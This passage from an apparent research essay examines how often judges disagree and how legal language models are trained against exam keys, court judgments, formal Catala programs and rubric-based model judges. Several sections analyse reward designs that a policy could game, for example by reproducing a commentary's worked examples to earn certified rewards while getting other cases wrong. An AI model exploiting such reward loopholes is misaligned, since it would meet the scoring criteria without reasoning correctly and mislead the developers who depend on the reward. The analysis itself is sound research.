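Temperature scaling nearly removed the calibration error but moved the model's probabilities further from the judges' votes. This happened because the judges were unanimous in 93 per cent of the test votes. A model that often cannot predict the Court's decision should give uncertain probabilities, but these are further from a vote of seven to nil. The distance measure therefore reflects both the model's uncertainty about the outcome and the disagreement among the judges. Scaling appears to help on the split votes, though Xu and colleagues warn against reading this as better agreement with the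 judges, since very flat probabilities are fairly close to any divided vote.

Training on vote shares barely changed the results, perhaps because so few of the training votes were split. Split cases were harder for the model as a group, but their difficulty had almost no correlation with how evenly the judges divided (−0.07). The test set had only 112 split votes, and LegalBERT is far smaller than current models, so these results are more informative about the two measures than about what modern systems can do.

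### Dissent in American courts

Federal appeals in the United States normally go to three judges, and the Supreme Court sits with nine. *Why (and When) Judges Dissent* (Epstein, Landes and Posner, 2011) found dissents in 62 per cent of Supreme Court cases from three terms between 1963 and 1990, and in 2.6 per cent of cases in the courts of appeals. The appeals figure divides the opinions with dissents by all cases that ended on the merits, including some that the parties settled or abandoned. Among 1,025 published appeals opinions from 1989 to 1991, the rate was 7.8 per cent.

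The Supreme Court's rate of disagreement has stayed high. In the 2024–25 term, 42 per cent of its opinions were unanimous, according to SCOTUSblog's *Final Stat Pack for the 2024-25 term* (Truscott and Feldman, 2025). Near the end of the next term, the news outlet KEYT put the unanimous share at 43 per cent of 50 decisions, with eight still to come, and noted that the last decisions of a term are rarely unanimous.

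Part of the gap between the two courts is due to the number of judges hearing each case. If each judge independently has a 5 per cent chance of taking the minority view, a panel of three will be divided in about 14 per cent of cases and a bench of nine in about 37 per cent.

Another part comes from what Epstein and colleagues call dissent aversion. A dissent takes effort to write and makes more work for the majority, which colleagues may resent. In the courts of appeals, majority opinions are about 20 per cent longer when there is a dissent. The dissenter gets little in return, because later courts rarely cite dissents. Appeals judges also have less time to dissent than Supreme Court justices, because they each write about 54 majority opinions a year, compared with eight to ten for a justice. Epstein and colleagues predicted that dissents would be rarer in courts with heavy caseloads and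 in small courts, where the same judges often sit together, and the appeals data supported both predictions.

Justices also change sides between the private conference vote and publication. At least one did so in 36.6 per cent of cases in a study of the 1969 to 1985 terms that Epstein and colleagues cite. The switchers generally joined the majority. Justice Byron White, for example, moved to the majority in 22.5 per cent of the cases where he had first voted with the minority, but moved the other way in only 3.3 per cent. A well-written draft opinion could have persuaded some justices to switch. Persuasion seems less likely to explain the link with caseload, because a busy court has no obvious reason to produce better arguments.

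A published vote therefore understates how many judges would have disagreed if each had decided alone. The European votes may also understate disagreement, because those judges hear cases together too.

### Comparing judges who sit alone

Many decisions come from a single judge, so there is no vote to count. Researchers instead compare how often different judges grant the same kind of request. The comparison works only if cases are assigned to judges at random, as they mostly are in American immigration courts, which decide whether people who fear persecution at home may stay in the country.

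*Measuring Inconsistency, Indeterminacy, and Error in Adjudication* (Fischman, 2014) explains what comparisons between judges can establish. The conference draft examines 2,593 asylum claims that Chinese applicants brought in the New York Immigration Court in 2003. Among the judges who decided at least 50 of these claims, one granted 2 per cent and another 89 per cent, with the others spread fairly evenly in between. An applicant's prospects clearly depended on the judge. But the grant rates do not show the probability that two judges would decide a randomly chosen case differently, which Fischman calls inconsistency.

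Suppose judge A would grant 20 of 100 files and judge B would grant 35 of the same 100. How often they disagree depends on which files each would grant.

| How the grants overlap | Both grant | Only A grants | Only B grants | Both refuse | Disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B grants everything that A grants | 20 | 0 | 15 | 65 | 15 |
| The judges' choices are unrelated | 7 | 13 | 28 | 52 | 41 |
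| They never grant the same file | 0 | 20 | 35 | 45 | 55 |

The difference between the two rates, 15 per cent, is the least disagreement possible. In general, if the judges' grant rates are p and q, they disagree on at least |p − q| of the cases and at most the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. Fischman's draft gives the maximum in this example as 45 per cent, but its own formula gives 55; 45 per cent is the share of cases that both judges would refuse at that maximum. Two judges who each grant half of their cases have identical rates, but they could agree on every case or on none.

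Disagreement is at its minimum only if both judges rank the applicants in the same order and one requires a stronger claim than the other. Supreme Court votes offer a check on how realistic this is, because the justices decide the same cases. A standard database codes 29 per cent of Justice Clarence Thomas's votes from 2000 to 2009 as liberal, and 62 per cent of Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg's. With those rates, the two could have disagreed in anywhere from 33 to 91 per cent of cases. They disagreed in 41 per cent, near the bottom of the range. It is unknown whether immigration judges come as close to ranking applicants in the same order.

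Fischman estimates an average inconsistency of between 28.8 and 51.7 per cent across the New York asylum judges. This is the chance that a typical claim would have had a different result if the court had assigned it to a different judge.

### Many judges, one file

Researchers can measure disagreement directly by giving the same case file to many judges. In 1974, Anthony Partridge and William Eldridge asked 50 federal judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont to propose sentences based on the same 20 files. For one man convicted of extortion, the proposals ranged from three years in prison to 20 years and a $65,000 fine.

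Fischman lists the usual objections to such surveys. The judges read a file but hear no advocates, write no reasons and send nobody to prison, and they might decide a real case more carefully. Sentencing councils, in which judges separately recommend sentences for actual offenders before discussing them, come closer to real conditions.

The rate of disagreement in sentencing also depends on what counts as disagreement. Nearly every case will be contested if any difference in months counts, but far fewer will be if only the choice between prison and release does. Most sentencing questions are underdeterminate in Solum's sense, so two judges who choose different sentences may both have applied the law correctly. Most people would think the extortion sentences differ too much to treat offenders equally, but that does not show that any of the judges made a legal mistake.

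### From disagreement to indeterminacy and error

The same distinction applies to the asylum judges. Fischman separates inconsistency from indeterminacy, the share of cases in which the law does not require a unique result, and from error, the share in which a judge's decision conflicts with a result the law does require. Records of decisions do not determine either share on its own, but they limit which combinations of the two are possible.

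If each of the 100 files has one right answer, Judge A's total of 20 grants and Judge B's total of 35 cannot both be correct. Whatever the correct total is, the two judges together make at least 15 mistakes, an average error rate of at least 7.5 per cent. If neither judge ever errs, the law must allow either result in at least 15 of the files. Between these two cases, each file that the law leaves open lowers the minimum number of mistakes by one, so five open files would leave at least ten mistakes.

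On the New York data, anyone who agrees with Dworkin that practically every case has a right answer must accept that at least 20 per cent of the decisions were wrong. If 20 per cent of the claims had no single right answer, at least 10 per cent of the decisions were still wrong. Anyone who holds that no judge ever erred, as the prediction theory of law implies, must accept that at least 84 per cent of the claims had no single right answer. The records give no reason to prefer one of these positions to another.

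These are minimum rates of error, because judges can agree and still be wrong. Fischman imagines a court whose two judges make the same wrong decision in every case. When a third judge who is always right joins them, inconsistency rises but the share of wrong decisions falls.

The asylum figures also combine disagreements about law with disagreements about fact. A judge has to interpret the phrase "well-founded fear of persecution" and decide whether to believe the applicant. Two judges who read the statute identically could disagree because only one found the applicant's story credible. Whether the story is true has an answer, but neither judge can check it, as with the delivery date in the case of the burnt records.

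### Which questions reach a court

Court records cover only the disputes that people brought and did not settle. Fischman describes a model by the economists George Priest and Benjamin Klein in which parties settle the strongest and weakest claims, leaving cases that each side is about equally likely to win. Judges who would rank all possible disputes in the same order might then show no common order among the cases they hear, and their disagreement could approach the maximum. The New York asylum claims were filtered in a similar way, since they reached the court only after officials had refused them, and applicants with obviously strong claims had mostly left the pool by then.

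The Supreme Court chooses which cases to hear. A book quoted by Legalytics, a newsletter on legal data, reports dissents in almost 33 per cent of the appeals court decisions that the Court agreed to review, and in fewer than 10 per cent of those it declined. The Court may be looking for divided cases, but a dissent also draws attention to a case, and some judges may dissent for that purpose. Either way, the justices' rate of disagreement is measured on questions that had already proved difficult. Vladeck (2023), a legal scholar who writes about the Court, complains that academic and popular accounts of its voting ignore this selection.

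The usual unanimity figures for the Supreme Court leave out the full Court's rulings on applications, such as requests for emergency relief. Vladeck (2026), in *255. Closing the Book on OT2025*, counts 133 of these rulings in the 2025–26 term. They are in addition to the 57 argued cases that Supreme Court Report's *October Term 2025* lists as decided by written opinion.

Selection raises the measured rate of disagreement above the rate for legal questions in general, while dissent aversion lowers it. Both affect the courts of appeals, so the 2.6 per cent dissent rate there could be higher or lower than the share of legal questions on which judges would divide.

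### Agreement among graders

Judges don't vote on a language model's answers, so researchers have to recruit several experts to grade the same answer. *Tasks and Roles in Legal AI* (Koenecke, Stiglitz and colleagues, 2025) compares the difficulty of doing this in law and in healthcare. In both fields the best course is often unclear, and a good choice can still turn out badly, so the outcome may not show which expert was right. Legal labels can be hard even for trained readers. For example, deciding which precedent controls a case may depend on concepts that experts dispute.

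Graders can agree that an answer meets written criteria while disagreeing about whether it is right. In HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025, physicians judged whether model answers to health questions met such criteria. Two physicians could agree that an answer tells the patient to go to hospital but disagree about whether the patient needs to go. Lawyers who score answers against a fixed rubric can likewise agree on the score but disagree about the law.

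Raw percentages of agreement mislead when one verdict is much more common than the other. Suppose two physicians check 100 answers for dangerous advice, and each flags five, but only one answer is flagged by both. They agree on 92 of the 100 answers, but 91 of those are answers that neither flagged. Of the nine answers that at least one physician flagged, they agree on only one.

Krippendorff's alpha corrects for this by comparing the observed disagreement with what chance would produce:

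α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Dₒ is the share of paired verdicts that differ. Dₑ is the share that would differ if all the verdicts were paired at random. Perfect agreement gives an alpha of 1, and agreement no better than chance gives 0. Researchers often ask for at least 0.8 before they rely on a set of labels. For the two physicians, Dₒ is 0.08. Since 5 per cent of their verdicts are flags, Dₑ is about 2 × 0.05 × 0.95, or 0.095, and alpha is about 0.16.

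The votes of Thomas and Ginsburg give nearly the same alpha. They disagreed in 41 per cent of cases, and 45.5 per cent of their combined votes were liberal, so chance alone would have produced disagreement in about 50 per cent, which makes alpha about 0.17. Thomas and Ginsburg agreed 59 per cent of the time and the other pair 92 per cent, yet both pairs did only slightly better than chance. Open questions and careless graders both lower alpha, so a low value still doesn't show which is the cause.

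### What share of questions is contested

Each of the court measures counts something slightly different as disagreement.

| Setting | What counts as disagreement | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| European Court of Human Rights (Xu and colleagues) | At least one judge dissents on an alleged violation | About 7% |
| US courts of appeals, all cases ended on the merits (Epstein and colleagues) | At least one dissent | 2.6% |
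| US courts of appeals, published opinions (Epstein and colleagues) | At least one dissent | 7.8% |
| US Supreme Court, three terms from 1963 to 1990 (Epstein and colleagues) | At least one dissent | 62% |
| US Supreme Court, 2024–25 (SCOTUSblog) | The decision is not unanimous | 58% |
| New York asylum claims, 2003 (Fischman) | Two randomly chosen judges would differ | 29–52% |

Unlike the other rows, the asylum row gives the rate at which two randomly chosen judges differ, and converting the European figure to that measure widens the contrast. When a bench splits six to one, two of its judges picked at random differ only 29 per cent of the time. If every European vote had come from a chamber of seven, a random pair would have differed on 2 to 3 per cent of the alleged violations, about a tenth of the lowest estimate for the asylum judges. The asylum judges decided alone and had to assess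 whether applicants were telling the truth. The European judges conferred, and according to Xu and colleagues their court "does not engage in evidentiary reasoning".

The rate of disagreement also grows with the number of experts. In the earlier example of judges with a 5 per cent chance of taking the minority view, a panel of 20 would be divided on 64 per cent of questions. The figure would be much lower if a question counted as divided only when a sizeable minority, such as a quarter of the panel, disagreed with the rest. None of these rates carries over to a training set. To measure the rate there, the compiler would have to choose a group of experts, have them answer the actual questions separately, and decide how large a minority makes a question contested.

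## Answer keys, court outcomes and formal programs as verifiers

Polling experts on every training question is slow and expensive, so developers of legal models usually rely on answers that already exist. Some use answer keys from law exams, and others use court judgments. In April 2026, Heydari and Leowald proposed a third option, in which a model translates statutes into computer programs and a checker tests them. Depending on the method, a full reward means that the model's output matched an exam key, matched a court's judgment, or passed the checker's tests.

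| Verifier | What it stores | What it compares with this | What a full reward certifies | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examination key | The options the examiners marked as correct | The options the model picks | The model agreed with the examiners | Questions without a short list of options |
| Court outcome | A court's decision, such as the charge and sentence | The model's prediction | The model predicted what one court did | Disputes that never reached a judgment |
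| Formal program | Tests and constraints for a statute written as code | The program the model writes | The program passes the tests and obeys the constraints | Judgements that the program takes as inputs |

### Examination keys

In *Unilaw-R1*, Cai, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on Chinese multiple-choice law questions, most of them from a public collection of 26,365. Each question has four options, one or more of which are correct.

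Training began with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. For the examples, the team had a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, answer the questions, and kept the answers that matched the key. They also took a tenth of the mismatches, gave another model the question and the key's answer, and asked it for an explanation. Mismatches were probably common, since DeepSeek-R1 scored only 55.2 per cent on the 800 questions kept for testing. A mismatch may mean that DeepSeek-R1 was wrong, that the key is wrong, or that lawyers disagree about the question. The procedure treats all three alike, so on a contested question the new model learns only from arguments for the key's side.

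The second stage used GRPO on 8,000 questions, with the reward

R = 0.9 × accuracy + 0.1 × format + 0.1 × legal validity

Accuracy and format are each scored 0 or 1. Legal validity is scored 0, 1 or 2 by a small language model that checks, among other things, whether the reasoning covers every option and cites statutes properly. The validity score does not depend on the quality of the argument alone, because a 2 requires reasoning consistent with the reference answer. A correct choice with worthless reasoning can earn a reward of 1.0. A careful defence of another option earns 0.1 for format and at most 0.2 for validity, and the full 0.2 only if the judge model fails to detect the mismatch with the reference answer.

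The model answered 33.3 per cent of the test questions correctly after supervised fine-tuning alone, and 39.5 per cent after both stages. Adding the validity reward sped up training and raised accuracy, but accuracy here means agreement with the answer key. Cai and colleagues did not evaluate the reasoning step by step, which they list as a limitation along with the restriction to multiple-choice questions.

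Examiners normally try to write questions with one defensible answer, so an answer key suits exam questions better than it suits most disputes. If an examiner asked about Tom's Sunday contract, the options would probably be "valid" and "invalid", with no option for a candidate who thought the statute left the matter open.

### What LegalΔ measures as confidence

Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Legal∆*, trained models on 6,981 examples drawn from examination questions and court judgments. They wanted to reward reasoning that contributes to a correct answer, so they scored each answer twice, once with the model's reasoning in front of it and once without. The score is the answer's average logit, a logit being the raw number that a model gives each candidate word before converting the numbers into probabilities. The difference between the two scores, ΔQ, then scales the reward for correctness:

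R = correctness × σ(0.2 × ΔQ)

The function σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. A correct answer earns 0.5 if the reasoning leaves the score unchanged, 0.73 if the reasoning raises it by 5 points, and 0.27 if the reasoning lowers it by 5. A wrong answer always earns 0. Reasoning that makes the model more confident in its answer therefore increases the reward when the answer matches the key and doesn't reduce it when the answer is wrong, so the model has no incentive to be cautious on questions it may get wrong.

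Dai and colleagues report that this reward improved the model's confidence, meaning that average logits rose during training. Higher logits do not necessarily mean higher probabilities. For example, two options with logits of 2 and 1 have probabilities of 73 and 27 per cent, and so do two options with logits of 12 and 11. The researchers also did not compare confidence with how often the answers were right, so they did not test calibration. Greater confidence would be an improvement only if the model had been underconfident before.

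For the 14-billion-parameter model, scaling the reward in this way raised accuracy at predicting criminal sentences from 56.2 to 67.1 per cent. This was by far the largest gain, and it came on a task where the law usually allows a range of sentences but the answer key contains only the one the court chose. Accuracy at calculating sums of money fell slightly, from 79.8 to 79.4 per cent.

### Court outcomes as rewards

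Kang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *JPO*, collected Chinese criminal judgments from 2024 to 2026 and trained models to predict the applicable articles of law, the charge and the sentence from the facts. Their reward for a predicted sentence Ŝ, when the court imposed S, is

exp(−ξ × |Ŝ − S| / S)

With ξ set to 3, as in the evaluation, a prediction of 30 months earns a reward of 0.61 if the court imposed 36. Partial credit suits sentencing better than an exact match, but the reward still depends on how close the prediction is to one judge's choice, not on whether it falls within the legal range. Suppose the law allows 24 to 48 months and the court chose 24. A lawful prediction of 48 months then earns 0.05, while an unlawful one of 20 months earns 0.61.

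Another part of the reward checks whether the steps of the answer are consistent with one another. One of its terms favors sentences close to the past average for the charge, so an unusual sentence loses credit even if the court imposed it. When the team removed the consistency rewards, the sentencing score of a 3-billion-parameter model fell from 0.536 to 0.481. This drop would be expected if judges mostly follow habit, and a model that learns the habit will also learn any bias in it. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that the judgments may contain historical biases and describe their rewards as proxies for legal reasoning. In their study, the reasoning scores correlated at 0.64 to 0.72 with the ratings of three legal experts.

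Other teams require an exact match. In *LegalEvolver*, Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026) train a model that searches statutes, precedents and sentencing guidelines before it predicts. They fine-tune it only on attempts in which the articles, charge and prison term all match the court's. If the model predicts 35 months and the court imposed 36, the attempt counts as a sentencing failure. The team compares such failures with successes to find which searches went wrong. If another judge would have imposed 35 months, the team is looking for a fault in research that may have been sound.

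Reinforcement learning has not always helped predict court judgments. *ReGal* (Nigam, Tyagi and colleagues, 2025) applied it to Indian cases, using AI feedback as the reward, and the resulting model did worse than models trained by supervised learning alone.

### Testing the court's label

A judgment establishes who won in a particular court on a particular date, but it does not show that the losing argument was legally wrong. Appeals sometimes show that the winning argument was legally wrong.

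In *Stewart v. Dutra Construction*, for example, the question was whether a dredge, a floating machine for digging up the seabed, was a "vessel". A federal appeals court held that it was not, following its own earlier ruling on a similar platform. The Supreme Court reversed in 2005. An answer key compiled in 2004 would therefore have rewarded "not a vessel", which a key compiled in 2006 would have marked wrong. Dworkin would say the 2004 key was wrong from the start, but Hart, if he placed the case in the penumbra, could say it was correct until the reversal.

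Labels taken from court outcomes can also depend on a single vote or on which judge is assigned the case. A judgment by nine votes to eight produces the same label as a unanimous one, although one changed vote would have reversed it. Even unanimous judgments can later be rejected, as *Pace v. Alabama* was by the Supreme Court. The New York asylum judges sit alone, and Fischman's estimates imply that a model that copied one of them perfectly would match another's decisions on only about 48 to 71 per cent of claims.

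Dou, Brena and colleagues (2026) included 242 American immigration appeals in *DeonticBench*, a test of reasoning from explicit rules. They used only decisions from 2022 to 2025, since over a longer period two similar cases could end differently just because the rules had changed. They labeled every outcome either "accepted" or "dismissed", and counted remands as accepted. A remand sends a case back to the original office, typically because evidence is missing or the office made a procedural error. The applicant may still lose, so "accepted" does not always mean that the applicant was entitled to the benefit.

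The facts in such datasets usually come from the judgment too, and judges write up the facts with the decision in mind. Dou and colleagues used a language model and human reviewers to separate the facts from the appeals office's analysis. They concede that the boundary between the two depends partly on the reviewers' instructions. A model trained on such summaries may never be given the facts that the losing side thought most important.

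### How Catala returns a value, a conflict or a gap

Formal programs avoid the need for a court to have decided each question. Statutes typically state a general rule and then add exceptions, and in *Catala* (2021), Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko introduced a programming language built around this pattern. A rule in Catala has a condition, a consequence and a list of exceptions. The software evaluates it as follows:

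- If exactly one exception applies, the result is that exception's value.
- If two or more exceptions apply, the result is a conflict error.
- If no exception applies and the condition is true, the result is the general consequence.
- If no exception applies and the condition is false, the result is empty, which signals a gap.

Suppose a statute gives tenants a heating allowance of 100 euros. Pensioners receive 150 euros instead, and residents of student housing receive 60.

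| Applicant | Result |
|---|---|
| Tenant aged 40 in a private flat | 100 |
| Pensioner who rents a private flat | 150 |
| Pensioner who studies and rents a room in student housing | Conflict |
| Homeowner aged 40 | Gap |

Heydari and Leowald interpret a conflict as an ambiguity that someone must resolve, and a gap as an omission in the statutory scheme. Both depend on how the programmer read the statute. A programmer who thinks the student-housing rule overrides the pensioner rule will nest one exception inside the other, and the program will return 60 without warning. The homeowner's case may not be a gap if the legislature meant homeowners to get nothing.

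Catala also detects only clashes and gaps among the rules. It does not decide whether someone who rents a mooring for a houseboat is a "tenant", which is a question in Hart's penumbra. The program takes the answer as an input and returns 100 or a gap accordingly. Writing law as code can still expose mistakes. Heydari and Leowald report that Catala helped reveal a bug in the official software for calculating French family benefits.

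### Heydari and Leowald's two guarantees

The proposed system has three layers. In the first, a language model translates statutes and precedents into an extension of Catala that can also express obligations, permissions and prohibitions. In the second, a small program called the kernel checks the translation. It rejects category mistakes, looks for conflicts and gaps, and uses a solver to search for counterexamples to general constraints such as "the tax owed is never negative." If the solver proves that a constraint has no counterexample, the constraint holds for every possible input. In the third layer, a language model explains the verified steps in ordinary language.

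For calculations, the kernel guarantees that the result follows from the formalised rules. One of their examples is the German law on deadlines. Suppose a letter that starts a one-month period arrives on 31 January 2026. Counting begins the next day, and the period would end on 31 February. That date does not exist, so the Civil Code substitutes the last day of the month, 28 February. Because this is a Saturday, the deadline moves to Monday 2 March.

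Heydari and Leowald call such calculations "purely algorithmic". That is true of this example because the German code has a rule for months that are too short. *Formalizing Date Arithmetic and Statically Detecting Ambiguities for the Law* (Monat, Fromherz and Merigoux, 2024) addresses cases where nobody has specified how to round such dates. The paper's tool tries to prove whether the choice of rounding affects a program's result, so a lawyer can at least find out when the ambiguity matters.

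The guarantee also depends on how strong the constraints are. In the deadline example, the solver checks that the deadline never falls before the triggering event or before the unextended deadline. A program that wrongly ended every period a day early would return Friday 27 February for the letter and satisfy both constraints, so only a worked example with a known answer would reveal the error.

For open-textured questions, meaning those whose terms leave room for judgement, the kernel guarantees only the structure of the argument. The paper's example is the power of the US Congress to regulate interstate commerce. If a law regulates neither the channels of commerce nor the people and things that move through them, courts use five factors to decide whether the activity substantially affects commerce. The language model marks each factor as supporting, opposing or neutral and gives a reason.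 The kernel checks that the model has addressed all five in the right order and that the conclusion is consistent with the answers.

The language model still judges whether an activity is "economic", the first of the five factors. Two arguments that give opposite answers to this question can both pass the check. This leaves room for reasonable dissent, but an absurd answer with a reason attached would also pass. The check can also unintentionally exclude some dissent. In the paper's version of the test, an activity that is not economic fails whatever the other factors show, so an advocate who weighed all five together would break the required structure.

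Heydari and Leowald propose a training reward that gives full marks to a program that passes the kernel's type check and a suite of tests, partial credit to one that passes only the type check, and no credit to one that fails the type check. The tests come from legal commentaries and worked examples. They did not train a model this way, and they describe their article as a theoretical foundation. Their evidence that the method is feasible includes an experiment in which GPT-4.1 translated French tax law into Catala code that was syntactically valid 88.8 per cent of the time, though syntactically valid code can still misstate the law.

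### Reinforcement learning on DeonticBench

The closest experiment is Dou and colleagues' training on DeonticBench. Its 6,232 tasks cover American taxes, airline baggage fees, housing law and immigration appeals. The model reads the rules and any facts, then writes a program in Prolog, a logic programming language. A solver runs the program and compares its output with a stored answer.

A program that gives the right answer earns 1, and one that runs but gives a wrong answer earns 0. A program that does not run can earn up to 0.2 if it uses the same named relations as a reference program, so it can score higher than one that runs but gives a wrong answer. Unlike the proposed kernel, this reward does not test the program on other facts.

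The team trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open model, and tested it on difficult questions held out of training. The scores below come from prompts that included worked examples. The last three rows use macro-F1, which averages performance over the two possible answers.

| Task | Original model | After supervised fine-tuning | After fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating tax (accuracy, %) | 1.3 | 1.3 | 5.4 |
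| Calculating baggage fees (accuracy, %) | 15.9 | 53.5 | 55.2 |
| Judging claims about tax law (macro-F1) | 29.1 | 41.6 | 44.0 |
| Immigration appeals (macro-F1) | 10.3 | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| Housing law (macro-F1) | 35.1 | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Most of the improvement came from supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning added at most 6 points, except when the team inserted a round of preference training before it. It then made its largest gain, raising the score on tax claims from 43.1 to 54.0. The margins of error are ten points or more in each direction for every task except calculating tax. Scores on that task, which should suit a formal program best, stayed below 10 per cent throughout. A follow-up, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models look up statutes as they worked. This improved the best results, but weaker models often did worse on numerical tasks.

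These results provide little evidence about contested questions, because reviewers removed ambiguous cases from the difficult set. Some answers in the wider collection still need qualification. For example, the stored answer to whether eviction cases in Michigan are first heard in municipal court is "yes". The statute provided with the question allows such cases to start in municipal court in districts where the district court is not operating. A lawyer would answer "in some places", which the yes-or-no format does not allow.

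### Replies to objections

Heydari and Leowald consider the objection that nearly every interesting legal question is open-textured, so formal checking would reach only trivial ones. They reply that precedent keeps closing open questions. *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), for example, settled whether growing marijuana for personal medical use is "economic". In a footnote they compare this with the dredge case, where the appeals court treated the earlier platform decision as settling the matter, and they note that the Supreme Court reversed. In 2004, a kernel loaded with the appeals court's precedents would have certified "not a vessel" with a valid proof.

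Their reply also relies on Horty's ranking of reasons, but their own language encodes rules instead. To apply the moped decision to the scooter, someone would have to turn it into a rule and choose how broad to make that rule, which lawyers often dispute when they argue about a precedent. A rule about "motorised vehicles" would also cover an electric wheelchair, and one about "mopeds" would not cover the scooter.

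Another objection is that the program may encode the wrong rule, in which case the kernel will verify a wrong conclusion. The authors accept this and suggest three ways to reduce the risk: worked examples from commentaries, automatically generated tests, and code printed beside the statute so that lawyers can review it paragraph by paragraph. The generated tests can uncover crashes, conflicts and gaps, but someone still has to supply the right answer for each case. Where two commentaries disagree, the test suite has to follow one of them, and it then works like any other answer key.

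DeonticBench suggests that applying the wrong rule is a serious problem in practice. Dou and colleagues examined the difficult questions that three leading models of 2025 failed on every attempt. In housing law, the models applied the wrong rule in 94 to 97 per cent of these failures, and programming bugs explained the rest. A type check cannot catch this error, because a program based on the wrong statute can still be well formed.

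The authors nevertheless describe their reward as "non-gameable in the relevant sense", because only outputs that the kernel can certify receive it. That is true, but a certificate covers only what the kernel checks. A policy could learn to reproduce the commentary's worked examples and still get other cases wrong. Citations pose a similar difficulty, since the authors want the kernel to confirm that a case cited in an open-textured argument exists and that the argument reports the case's reasoning faithfully.

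In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) rewarded a model for citations, legal jargon and length. Every case name they extracted from its answers to held-out questions passed a check of whether it looked plausible, but they conclude that only a case database can confirm that a case exists. Even a database could not confirm that an argument states the case's reasoning correctly, because lawyers can read the same decision broadly or narrowly.

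## Rubrics and model judges as rewards

Lawyers and doctors often give long, qualified answers to hard questions, and an exam key or a solver cannot assess such answers. Developers therefore write a rubric for each question and have a language model score the answer against it. A rubric can give credit for spotting an issue or explaining a risk as well as for reaching a conclusion. But someone has to choose the criteria, and anyone who writes a criterion naming the correct conclusion to a contested question is taking a side, just as they would be by writing an answer key.

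### From a checklist to a single number

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, turned this practice into a training method. Each question has its own rubric of k criteria. Criterion j has a weight wⱼ, and a model judge marks it as met (cⱼ = 1) or not met (cⱼ = 0). The reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets:

r = Σ wⱼcⱼ / Σ wⱼ

The formula is called explicit aggregation, and RLVR is the special case with one criterion, that the answer matches the key. The alternative is implicit aggregation, in which the judge is given the whole rubric and outputs one rating from 1 to 10, so how much each criterion counts depends on the judge.

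Rubrics written by experts are scarce, so the team had OpenAI models write most of them from a reference answer. The models labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and the team gave these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. (An answer earns the pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake.)

One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65-kilogram man with dangerously acidic blood should receive in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 because rapid correction is risky. One of the two essential criteria requires the lower figure. That criterion has a weight of 1, and the rubric's weights add up to 5.3, so an answer that recommended 100 milliequivalents and met every other criterion would earn (5.3 − 1)/5.3, or 0.81.

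GRPO can magnify this seemingly mild penalty for a different clinical judgement. Suppose the policy writes eight otherwise equally good answers, four recommending 150 and four recommending 100. The rewards are 1 and 0.81, with a mean of about 0.906 and a standard deviation of about 0.094, so the advantages are +1 and −1. A binary reward would produce the same advantages. Partial credit softens the penalty only when the answers in the group also differ in other ways.

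Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with several different rewards and tested it on HealthBench. When the judge had neither a rubric nor a reference answer, the trained model scored 23.9 per cent. A reference answer alone raised this to 31.7, a rubric written without a reference answer to 32.0, and a rubric written from one to 35.9. Rubrics written by people gave 34.8. A rubric written from a reference answer thus gains useful information, but it also adopts that answer's position on any disputed point. In the main experiments, GPT-4o-mini both supplied the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers, so part of the improvement may reflect that model's biases as a judge. Scores also rose on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test for which this is less of a concern.

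Rubrics can be used alongside answer keys. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubric research, cites another team's finding that combining the two as rewards worked better than using either alone.

### A rubric built around the verdict

Scale AI, the company where Gunjal's team worked, has applied the method to law. Its sample rubric concerns a firm that counts the stock in shops. The firm argued that its service was "electronic data processing", which West Virginia exempts from sales tax. Two of the criteria require the answer to recognise that the court ruled against the firm and to explain that the "true object" of the service was counting stock, so an answer that argued well for the exemption would fail both.

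The state's highest court ruled partly for each side, but the rubric's criterion allows for only one winner. According to the syllabus of Justice Starcher's opinion, recording information about a customer's stock creates data and is taxable, but processing that data electronically afterwards is exempt. A model that reported both parts of the ruling could therefore lose credit for correctness.

Scale AI trained a 4-billion-parameter model on 51 cases and reports that its accuracy rose from 71.79 to 79.49 per cent, compared with 76.92 per cent for GPT-4.1. The company says it used 41 test cases, but these percentages correspond to 28, 31 and 30 correct answers out of 39, so the trained model beat GPT-4.1 by one case.

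### LEGIT's trees of issues

Lee, On and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics*, built rubrics from court judgments on a much larger scale. Their dataset, LEGIT, contains 24,406 Korean district court judgments, 300 of which they kept for testing. A language model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, extracted the facts from each judgment and arranged the disputed issues in a tree. The root contains the claimant's demand and the court's final order. Each issue below it includes the parties' arguments and the court's conclusion, and may branch into narrower issues.

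In one case, a man was found dead with a rice cake in his mouth, and his beneficiaries sued an insurer for 54 million won. The policy covered sudden, fortuitous and external accidents. The paramedics had noted signs of choking, but the post-mortem did not establish the cause of death, and a witness said the man had often fainted after drinking. The court dismissed the claim.

The model receives the facts and the demand, and must predict the order and explain its reasoning. An answer earns 5 points for the correct order. For each of the N issues below the root of the tree, it earns 2/N points for raising the issue and another 3/N for also deciding it as the court did, so the maximum score is 10. The table shows the score for an answer that overlooks one of the three issues in the insurance case.

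| Part of the tree | Court's conclusion | Model's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final order | Claim dismissed | Claim dismissed | 5 |
| Does the insurer have to pay under the policy? | No | Raised, same conclusion | 0.67 + 1 |
| Was the death sudden and fortuitous? | Yes | Not raised | 0 |
| Did he choke on the rice cake, an external accident? | Not sufficiently proved | Raised, same conclusion | 0.67 + 1 |

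The answer earns 8.33 points. (The paper's own diagram gives 8.67, because it lists 1.67 points for coverage where the formula gives 1.33.)

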